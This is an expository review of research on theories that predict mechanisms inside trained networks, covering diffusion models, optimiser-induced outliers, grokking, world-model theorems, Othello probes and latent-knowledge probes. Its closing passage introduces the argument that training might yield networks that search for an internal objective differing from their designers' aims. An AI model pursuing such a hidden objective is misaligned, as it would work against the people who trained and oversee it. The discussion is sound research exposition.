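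Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, asked what the best possible model would do under two restrictions that come from convolutional networks. The first is locality, which means that the change to a pixel depends only on a small patch around it. The second is translation symmetry, which means that the same rule applies everywhere in the picture. The best model then pulls each pixel towards a weighted average of the central pixels of all patches in the training images. The weight of a training patch p is proportional to

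exp(−‖q − √α · p‖² / 2(1 − α))

where q is the patch around the pixel being changed, and α rises from 0 to 1 as the noise disappears. Patches that resemble q count for more, and by the end only the closest one matters.

Different parts of the picture can therefore follow different training images, and the result is a mosaic. Suppose the only training images are one all black and one all white, and the patches are 3 by 3 pixels. A perfect model could produce only those two pictures, but the restricted model can produce any pattern of black and white in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

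Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. The table shows the median r², which is 1 for a perfect match, for two kinds of convolutional network and for one with attention. The data sets contain handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (FashionMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10) and faces (CelebA).

| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR10 | CelebA |
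|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| UNet | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| UNet with attention | not tested | not tested | 0.77 | not tested |

These values come from the paper's main text, while its abstract gives 0.95 for the best network on CIFAR10. The theory also reproduces particular errors, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture develops without information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

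Kamb and Ganguli derived only part of the theory in advance. They measured the patch size in the trained networks and found that it shrinks as the picture takes shape, so they set it separately for each stage. They also had to allow for the edges of the picture, where blank padding reveals a pixel's position. For the UNet trained on faces, the formula worked better without translation symmetry. That network can use the whole picture at once to infer each pixel's position, which is useful when eyes and mouths are nearly always in the same places.

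Attention breaks the assumption of locality because it connects distant parts of the picture. The match fell to 0.77 over 100 pictures, still well above the 0.48 for a theory in which the network only reproduces training images. In many cases the network with attention seemed to turn part of the predicted mosaic into a recognisable object. Nobody had derived this step, and Kamb and Ganguli leave a theory of attention to future work.

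The comparison is unusually strict, since a wrong formula would be unlikely to match so many pictures. But the formula only describes what the network computes at each step and doesn't identify the layers or features that compute it. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) accordingly calls the account "a potential mechanism". Intervening on activations could test whether the network compares patches in anything like the way the formula describes.

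### What the calculations leave out

All these theories work from a summary of the data. Saxe and colleagues need only the correlations between items and properties. The theory for months of the year needs only a curve that gives the score for each interval between months, and the theory for categories replaces the interval with the number of steps in a hierarchy. Kamb and Ganguli keep every patch of every training image but discard what surrounded it.

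The predictions fail where a network uses information that the summary omits, such as the sentence around "May" or the far side of a picture. We can therefore partly anticipate where such a theory will not work before looking inside a model. Word scores also ignore word order, so they can't predict how a model represents who chases whom in "cats chase dogs".

Simon and colleagues, who include Karkada and Kamb, defend this kind of simplification. They argue that a useful theory has to give up detail, and compare deep linear networks to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and use as a guide to harder cases. They also acknowledge that real data have so far been hard to describe simply. Calendars, maps and family trees of animals are exceptions, because people worked out their structure long before language models existed. Nobody has a comparable summary for most of what a language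 model learns from text.

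## Can the training procedure predict which mechanisms form?

Many sets of weights compute the same function, and we can't predict from the architecture and data alone which set training will find. An argument about transformers that left this out led to a failed prediction.

Each component of a transformer reads the residual stream h by multiplying it by a table of weights A, and writes to it through another table B. Suppose we rotate the stream, so that h becomes Rh, and replace every A with ARᵀ and every B with RB. Because Rᵀ undoes R,

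(ARᵀ)(Rh) = Ah

Every component still receives the same input, so the network computes the same function, although the individual numbers in the stream, its coordinates, have changed. Researchers at Anthropic therefore expected no coordinate to be special. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature's direction should be spread over all of them, with a typical coordinate about 1/√1280, or 3%, of its length.

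Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers took values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes went above 6 or below −6.

They also wanted a measure that did not depend on a threshold, and chose kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far more extreme than the rest:

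kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [average of (xᵢ − μ)²]²

Here xᵢ is the value of coordinate i and μ is the average over coordinates. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. If 999 coordinates are 1 or −1 and one is 50, the kurtosis is about 510. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3. Randomly rotating the same activations lowered it to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values lined up with the coordinate axes.

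### Looking for the cause

The first possible cause was LayerNorm, which rescales the stream before each component reads it. The standard version subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, so it does not treat all directions alike. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version with a single scale and no subtraction. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

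Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested rounding as another cause. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But when the team rotated the weights of the trained model, its loss barely changed. They then trained two new models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, every layer read and wrote through the same rotation, so the stream's coordinates differed from those in which the layers computed. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation.

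Both models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of both streams was almost exactly 3. The outliers reappeared in the first model when the team looked at the activations in the layers' own coordinates, but the second model showed only a small effect. Large outliers therefore seem to form only when many layers share coordinates, and the model can perform well without the outliers.

This left Adam, the optimiser used to train most transformers. It keeps a running average m of each weight's slope and another, v, of the squared slope, and changes the weight by

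−ηm / (√v + ε)

where ε is a small constant. Suppose the slope of the loss is 4 for one weight and 1 for another. Gradient descent changes the first weight four times as much as the second. Adam's first step divides each slope by its own size, so it changes both by the same amount. If we describe the same two weights using axes turned by 45 degrees, the slopes become 3.54 and −2.12. Adam again takes steps of equal size along both axes, but in the original coordinates the first weight now changes and the second stays where it is. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, while the path of gradient descent does not.

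Elhage and colleagues only tentatively identified Adam as the cause, because they had done so by ruling out alternatives. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested this directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a model with 12 million parameters on children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, which averages recent slopes but does not rescale each weight's update. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value with Adam but stayed at about the normal value with gradient descent, although gradient descent took roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

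### Adam is not the only cause

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested the explanation while keeping Adam's rescaling. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, rotates the slopes with a fixed random rotation, applies Adam's calculation, and rotates the result back. If the outliers arise because Adam's axes match the model's coordinates, they should disappear with OrthoAdam.

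The models in the table have 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The gradient descent models trained eight times as long as the others. "Modified softmax" lets an attention head's weights add up to less than 1, so the head can attend to almost nothing.

| Optimiser | Softmax | Scale in normalisation | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
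| Adam | Modified | Single | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | Modified | Single | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | Modified | Single | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | Single | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | Standard | Single | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | One per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

The fourth row is strong evidence for the explanation, but the last two show that changing the optimiser isn't enough. With the standard softmax, a head has to attend somewhere even when no token is relevant, and its attention then tends to go to the first token. Most of the remaining outliers are at that token. In longer runs with the standard softmax, OrthoAdam cut the kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 at later tokens, but only from 515 to 446 at the first token.

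Normalisation also matters, although Elhage and colleagues had ruled out one aspect of it, LayerNorm's uneven treatment of coordinates. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, found outliers with every normalisation layer they tried, including one with no learned scale. When they removed these layers and made other changes to keep training stable, the outliers shrank greatly, even with Adam. Replacing Adam with SOAP, which applies Adam's calculation in axes derived from the slopes, reduced their version of kurtosis, which has a minimum of 1, from 61.4 to 5.1 in a standard transformer. They attribute extreme outliers to the combination of normalisation and an optimiser that scales each weight separately.

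Engineers care about outliers because they make it harder to store a model's numbers in fewer bits. A single huge value stretches the range, and most other values then round to the same number. When Kaul and colleagues stored the weights of a conventionally trained model with 350 million parameters in 4 bits, its perplexity rose from about 16 to more than 118,000. The perplexity of a model trained with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax rose only to 17.1.

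Recent work has turned to Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each matrix of weights as a whole. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, combined it with a single normalisation scale and an extra projection of the input vectors, and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens without extreme outliers. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that the optimiser's effect must be separated from the architecture's. *Outlier Safe Pre Training* (2025), a copy of the project's code page, has a table that allows this roughly. In shorter runs, kurtosis exceeded that of a normal distribution by 1,819 with Adam and by 361 with Muon alone.

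*Beyond Outliers* (2025) likewise found that Muon gave the lowest ratio of largest to median activation among the optimisers it tested. *S2D* (2026) reports large outliers with both Muon and a variant of Adam in a model that handles images and text. But it measured them inside an MLP, where the rotation argument does not apply because a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately.

The same reasoning now gives predictions about optimisers. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) works out that rotating the weights in a way that leaves the function unchanged does not affect the update rules of gradient descent or Muon, but does affect those of Adam and several related optimisers. In attention heads, for example, rotating two of the weight tables together leaves the attention scores the same. Singh trained two transformers that started as the same function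 but differed by such a rotation. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of the two tables differed by 56%. Under gradient descent, they did not diverge, apart from rounding error.

### When generalising costs less than memorising

A theory of grokking, which concerns a different part of the training procedure, has done better. Grokking is the long delay between memorising and generalising in networks such as the one that learned to add modulo 113. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to competition between two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises.

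Both circuits can answer every training question, but the loss keeps falling if the network becomes more confident, which requires larger scores and usually larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way. The total loss is

L(θ) + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α is the strength of the decay. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network will memorise first. Training can then lower the total loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the other.

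The cost of memorising should rise with the number of training examples, D, because each new example is something else to store. The cost of the generalising circuit should stay the same, because it already answers the new example correctly. As a simple illustration, suppose that reaching a given level of confidence takes a squared weight size of cD for the memorising circuit and g for the generalising one. The penalties are αcD/2 and αg/2, which are equal when

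D = g/c

This is the critical dataset size, above which generalising incurs a smaller weight decay penalty than memorising. The actual penalty for memorising need not grow linearly with dataset size, but as long as it grows, there can be a crossing point. The strength of weight decay, α, cancels out, so it should not affect the crossing point.

The team first checked how large the weights had to be for each mechanism. They trained one-layer transformers on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared them with networks whose scores came almost entirely from the trigonometric algorithm. The weights needed to produce a given score grew with the dataset in the memorising networks but not in the others, though results varied a lot between random starts.

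They then derived an effect that they believed nobody had reported, which they called ungrokking. If a network has learned to generalise and then continues training on fewer examples than the critical number, memorising becomes the more efficient solution, so the network should lose its ability to answer new questions even if it has already seen all of those examples. Researchers already knew that networks can forget old tasks when they learn new ones, but the theory also predicted that this effect would have a sharp threshold and would not depend on the strength of weight decay.

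Both predictions held. The team trained networks on all the sums to perfect accuracy, then continued training them on subsets of various sizes. Final accuracy on the sums outside the subset fell sharply from very high to almost zero as subset size decreased, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay nearly coincided. The team found the same pattern on other tasks.

The second new effect, semi-grokking, is a late rise to only middling accuracy. Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so training might settle on one of them or on a mixture, and a mixture would produce semi-grokking. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory did not strictly imply this. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly ended with middling accuracy, in one case 83%. Many others stayed at such a level for millions of passes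 through the data before generalising fully. The researchers suspect that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have done so with more training.

Ungrokking is therefore the better evidence, because the prediction was specific, came from the theory, and could easily have failed. However, the experiment changed the training data rather than the activations, and inferred which circuit dominated from accuracy on new sums. The theory also assumes that both circuits exist. It could not have predicted that the generalising circuit would use trigonometry, and it doesn't explain why that circuit is slower to learn.

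There are rival explanations of grokking. Thilak and colleagues proposed in 2022 that sudden spikes in the loss cause it, but Varma and colleagues saw grokking in runs without spikes. Ziming Liu and colleagues argued that a network generalises once it has enough data to determine the right representation, but this does not explain semi-grokking. In 2023, Liu and colleagues showed that very large starting weights can produce grokking on ordinary tasks too. Varma and colleagues think this fits their account, because large weights could slow down the generalising circuit.

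The most serious difficulty is that grokking can occur without weight decay, though usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits, but they did not test this. They also doubt that the sharp change would carry over directly to language models, which need many circuits that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed.

### Stages of training

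Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, also describes a trade-off between fit and complexity, but it doesn't start from weight decay. It considers an ideal Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights after seeing n examples. For a region of similar solutions, the theory gives a quantity called the free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ log n + constant

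where L is the loss of the best solution in the region and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. The learner favours the region with the lowest F. When n rises from 100 to 1,000, the weight on the loss grows tenfold while the weight on complexity grows by only half. The learner should therefore switch at certain points from simple solutions with a high loss to complex ones with a low loss.

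In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested this on the 2022 toy model, with six features in two dimensions. One solution arranges five features as a pentagon and ignores the sixth, and another arranges all six as a hexagon.

| Solution | Loss L | Complexity λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

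In the pentagon, the direction and bias of the ignored feature can vary without changing the loss. The hexagon fixes these three numbers, and each adds a half to λ. From the free energy, the team calculated that the learner should switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. They then drew samples from the learner's probabilities, using ten datasets of each size, and saw the switch between 600 and 700 examples. The shapes were already known, but the calculation closely predicted when one would replace the other.

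However, ordinary training keeps the number of examples fixed while the weights change from step to step, and the formula doesn't include training steps. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples and found that the loss often stayed level while the weights were near one of the known shapes, then dropped suddenly. The estimated complexity rose with each drop. They described these stages from the experiments rather than predicting them, and they had chosen some of the starting points to make the stages easier to see.

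The switch from pentagon to hexagon did not show up in ordinary training. The team suggests that it might be very unlikely at any one step. They hypothesize that every sudden change during training has a counterpart in the Bayesian learner, but that not every change in the Bayesian learner has one in training. This fits most of the changes they saw, though their analysis of two others was inconclusive.

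They also propose estimating λ as other networks train, up to large language models. A jump in the estimate could show when something inside the model changed, but researchers would still have to inspect the model to identify the new mechanism.

### When the optimiser matters

The algebra behind the failed prediction about coordinates was correct, and Elhage and colleagues confirmed it by rotating a trained model and getting the same outputs. But the algebra shows only that rotated versions of a network are equally good. The prediction also assumed that training is equally likely to reach each version. That is true if neither the distribution of random starting weights nor the update rule depends on the choice of coordinates, as is the case with gradient descent.

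Caples and Neuhaus conclude that the mathematical theory of transformers was not flawed but left out training. However, the prediction was about trained networks, so leaving out training was a flaw in the prediction. Adam's formula was public, so a theorist could have noticed in advance that the argument didn't apply. That would have been a reason to withdraw the prediction, but it would not have provided a better one. Caples and Neuhaus say it is still an open question exactly how Adam causes features to line up with coordinates.

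Varma and colleagues could ignore most details of the optimiser because they were predicting where training would end up, which depends largely on weight decay. They could say much less about how long it would take. Chen and colleagues left the optimiser out of their calculation altogether. Their results were accurate for an ideal learner, but not for which changes occur in training.

The optimiser can affect what a network computes as well as the coordinates it uses. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), small transformers trained with gradient descent on a task with several values of a "skip" generalised to a value they had not seen, while those trained with Muon did not. The paper argues that Adam, like Muon, lacks gradient descent's preference for simple solutions. The theory of deep linear networks, in which networks learn broad categories before fine ones, assumes gradient descent,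 so its predictions need separate tests on models trained with Adam or Muon.

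## Do theories of rational agents predict world models and beliefs inside networks?

Predictions that depend on the optimiser may fail when engineers switch to another one. Some theorems about rational agents avoid this problem because they assume nothing about training or architecture. They show what information a system must have about its surroundings if it can achieve certain results. If they also described the inside of a network, that description would apply to any sufficiently capable system, including ones nobody has built yet.

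### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) hoped that a proof would "predict modes of brain operation that the experimenter could seek".

In their theorem, a regulator responds to a system whose state varies, and the state s and the response r together determine an outcome z. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

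H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

which is low when the outcome is nearly always the same. They prove that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy always responds to a given state in the same way, so that r = h(s) for some function h.

To see why, suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by favouring the response that leads to the more common one. For example, if two outcomes have probabilities of 60% and 40%, moving ten percentage points from the second to the first lowers the entropy from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. An optimal regulator therefore never responds to the same state in ways that lead to different outcomes. If the two responses lead to the same outcome, one is unnecessary, and the simplest regulator doesn't use it.

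Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its response is a function, h, of the system's state. They concluded that the brain must model its environment. But h can be any function, including one that gives the same response to every state. Despite the paper's title, the theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator, because a successful regulator can be more complicated than necessary. Low entropy need not be good either, since a thermostat that always keeps a room at 45°C holds the entropy of the temperature at zero.

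John Wentworth (2021) adds in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. In his repaired version, the regulator receives some information, stores part of it, and only later learns which decision it faces. For example, someone might read today's weather reports and then have to bet on tomorrow's weather without looking at them again. They need to remember only the probability of rain if that is the only possible bet, but the probability of every kind of weather if any bet is possible. Wentworth proves that a regulator that always decides optimally, stores as little as possible and faces a wide enough range of decisions must store exactly the probabilities of the system's states, given the information it received.

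The theorem describes what is inside the regulator, and the stored probabilities are much like the belief states of an optimal predictor. It doesn't specify how the regulator encodes them, and training doesn't guarantee perfect decisions or minimal storage.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) needs far weaker assumptions. It proves that if a system can keep itself or its surroundings within set limits, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs that it updates in response to its senses. But on their account the observer imposes the model on the system, and because the model may be trivial, an experimenter can't use the theorem to decide what to look for in a network.

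### Agents that adapt to changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, require more of the agent, which must still choose well after someone changes the environment, without retraining and given only a description of the change. A change might fix a variable at some value, shift it, or be a random choice between several such changes. They prove that, in almost all environments, the agent's best choices under all these changes determine which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, among the variables that affect its success.

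Suppose an agent gains a point for carrying an umbrella in the rain, loses a point for carrying one when it is dry, and scores zero without one. We tell it that someone has forced the needle of a barometer to "fair", except that with probability q they have made it rain instead. We then raise q until the agent starts to carry the umbrella. At that point, its expected gain is zero:

q + (1 − q)(2p − 1) = 0

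where p is the probability of rain when someone forces the needle to "fair". If the agent switches at q = 1/3, then p = 1/4. If forcing the needle to "stormy" gives the same value of p, the needle does not affect the weather. By asking about many such mixtures, we can recover the whole causal structure.

For an agent that is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to its shortfall, and the recovered model may miss weak causal links. The proofs also require that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect they could relax this condition. The agent must also cope with changes to every variable, a stronger condition that few real systems could meet.

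### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that pursue many goals in an environment with fixed rules and a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

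Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues show how to estimate it from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method gives the agent a choice between two mutually exclusive goals, such as having a lever open a door at most k times in 100 tries or more than k times. A capable agent will pursue whichever goal it is more likely to achieve. If it changes its choice when k reaches about 70, the lever works about 70% of the time.

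For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is 0.24 for goals with 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01, the error at 101 steps can be 0.015, which is larger than P itself, so an agent can be competent without knowing much about rare events.

A counterpart to the theorem covers agents that care only about the state immediately after their next action. Nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from such an agent's choices, even if they are optimal. So the theory specifies a kind of agent that needs no world model, as well as kinds that need one.

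In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the average error fell roughly as 1/√n, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

### Behaviour and mechanism

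Both sets of proofs recover the world model from the agent's choices, not from its activations. The same questions would recover the same probabilities from an agent that was just an enormous table listing an action for every situation and goal, although that agent would never calculate or look up a probability. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

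The theorems therefore do not predict a mechanism. A real network is much too small to hold such a table, so it probably computes its choices from something more compact. But this size limit is an additional premise, similar to Wentworth's assumption that storage is scarce, and we can't infer from it which layer to examine or what to look for there.

### A board inside a network

Researchers can look for a world model directly in board games because they know the true state of the game. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

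Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each token named the square where a player had placed a disc. The network never saw a board or any rules, but its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. This was not simply memory, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team removed all training games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

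They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe reported a board with one disc changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the new board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12 after the adjustment. On boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

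The failure of the linear probes was a problem for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. Neel Nanda reasoned that the network should still represent the board linearly in some form, and that the probes' labels might be wrong. The network predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so it only needs to distinguish the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg therefore trained new probes on the same network, with the squares labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty" (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023).

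| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the first layer probed | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The new labels matter because a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and no linear probe can compute this from separate directions for ownership and turn. Averaged over a typical game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the others would score about 75%, as the linear probe did with the old labels.

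Interventions also became simpler. Adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at every layer changed a disc's owner, and the predicted moves then had an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. When the intervention emptied an occupied square, the average was 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

This was a small success for the linear representation hypothesis, which led Nanda to look for a linear representation of the board after a published experiment had apparently ruled one out. But the hypothesis did not specify which labels to use, and if these had failed, he could have tried others. The result is convincing because the labels follow from a symmetry in the rules, so a theorist could have chosen them without seeing any activations. The result also isn't limited to one network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023)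 found that the linear probe worked even on a one-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and reports further evidence that they learn the board's layout.

Richens and colleagues object that such intervention tests risk circular reasoning, because requiring the network to respond consistently to a changed board assumes that it already has a causal model. But the researchers measured the Othello network's consistency rather than assuming it, and the network could have responded to the edits with random or illegal moves.

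### Many local rules

The Othello network's internal representation of the board explains only part of what the network does. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often reached the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board could first be read correctly. Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the board representation still worked at this stage, with 0.11 errors on average, which suggests that the network uses it alongside other methods.

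In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics". They found neurons that seemed to follow rules about a few squares. For example, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The rule is often right but not always, because it doesn't check whose discs they were. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automates the search for such neurons by fitting decision trees, which are branching sequences of simple questions about the board.

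A network can have both local rules and a world model, since it could use hundreds of rules to work out the board and hundreds more to find legal moves from it. Someone who knew only that the network would represent the board could not have predicted these rules. The rules might also fail in positions where a general procedure would succeed.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a different kind of world model in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets, and it learned to predict their next positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravity explains such orbits with a force

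F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the transformer had learned something like this law, the team trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the forces. They then used a program that searches for a formula to fit its predictions. The formulas looked nothing like Newton's law, and they differed between samples of solar systems.

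The team used a similar method on Othello models. When they trained a model further to report the board, it often got squares wrong, but the board it reported tended to allow the same next moves as the real one. They concluded that the model had learned to group positions by their legal moves more than by the board itself.

This result is compatible with the 99.6% accuracy of the linear probes because the experiments measure different things. A probe trained on many games tests whether information about the board is present, while Vafa and colleagues' method tests which distinctions the model relies on when it learns a related task from a few examples. A network could encode the whole board and still generalise more easily from the list of legal moves.

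The two sides also define "world model" differently, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines it by what is inside the network. A simple function, such as a linear probe, must turn the network's activations into a simplified state of the world. To exclude trivial cases, the definition also requires that no similarly simple function recover that state from the input or the output alone. The world model is causal if it helps determine some aspect of the output. The Othello board largely fits this definition, even if the network also relies on brittle rules.

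Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model by a network's activations and deliberately leave out how the world changes in response to actions. Richens and colleagues use the term to mean a model of those changes, which they recover from behaviour. Vafa and colleagues also judge a model by its behaviour, but they ask whether it generalises as if it had learned the underlying state or law. Under the definition based on activations, the orbit model could have a world model if its activations encoded the planets' positions and speeds, even though it had not learned the law of gravity.

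The agent theorems give little reason to expect the orbit model to learn Newton's law of gravitation. The model only had to continue undisturbed orbits, which Kepler could describe as ellipses without knowing the law. If a network had to predict accurately after someone changed a planet's mass or moved it to a new distance, Richens and Everitt's theorem would give more reason to expect its predictions to encode how force depends on mass and distance. Even then, its activations might not contain the force as a separate quantity.

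### Searching for beliefs

Theories of rationality also constrain beliefs. A rational agent that gives a statement a probability of 0.8 must give its negation 0.2. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues argued that if a language model represents whether statements are true, this representation should obey the same rule. They used the rule to train a probe to find such a representation, without labels for which answers were correct.

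For each yes-or-no question, they gave the model one version of the text with the answer "yes", x⁺, and one with the answer "no", x⁻. A linear probe then assigned each version a probability p of being true. They trained the probe to minimise the average of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. On its own, this would allow the probe to output 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises uncertainty. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

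The probe could also reach a low loss by detecting whether the text contains "yes" or "no". To prevent this, the team subtracted the average activation of the "yes" versions from each "yes" version's activation, did the same for the "no" versions, and rescaled both sets. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so researchers need other information to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true".

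Across six language models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also remained accurate when prompts encouraged wrong answers. These results suggested that a simple rule of rationality could locate knowledge inside a model, even when the model's output is false.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that the rule does not single out truth. Take any property that each question either has or lacks, such as whether it mentions a banana, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Now set

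p(x⁺) = h, p(x⁻) = 1 − h

An irrelevant property can have zero loss if it always gives either a statement or its negation a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0. The model's actual beliefs have a higher loss when they are uncertain. For example, if the model gives a statement a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.2, the loss is 0.04. The search can therefore select the irrelevant property over the model's beliefs.

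The proof allows the probe to be any function, whereas Burns and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe can find the banana property only if the activations contain a direction that combines that property with the answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method on real language models. They added either "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of film reviews, and the probes often learned to detect the added word instead of whether the review was positive. In another experiment, the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes tended to find her opinion instead of the correct answer.

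Adding more laws of probability as constraints might exclude the banana feature, but not necessarily Alice's opinion, because a language model can represent a character's beliefs and those beliefs can be perfectly consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect other unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

The proof and the experiments show that a consistent representation need not be one of truth, but they don't refute the original prediction that a representation of truth would be consistent. Researchers can therefore still use consistency to help rule out candidates they have found in another way. To test whether a remaining candidate is the model's own belief, they could change it and check whether the model acts differently on tasks that depend on the statement's truth, while its answers about what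 Alice thinks stay the same.

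## Did alignment theory foresee search and goals inside trained networks?

Theorems about rational agents describe what an agent must know about its surroundings, but not how it uses that knowledge to choose an action. It might search, meaning it considers several options, estimates where each would lead, and picks the best. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argued that training might produce networks that search in this way to pursue an objective of their own. The argument matters to AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Training selects a network for its outputs, so its internal objective could differ from the one its designers intended.

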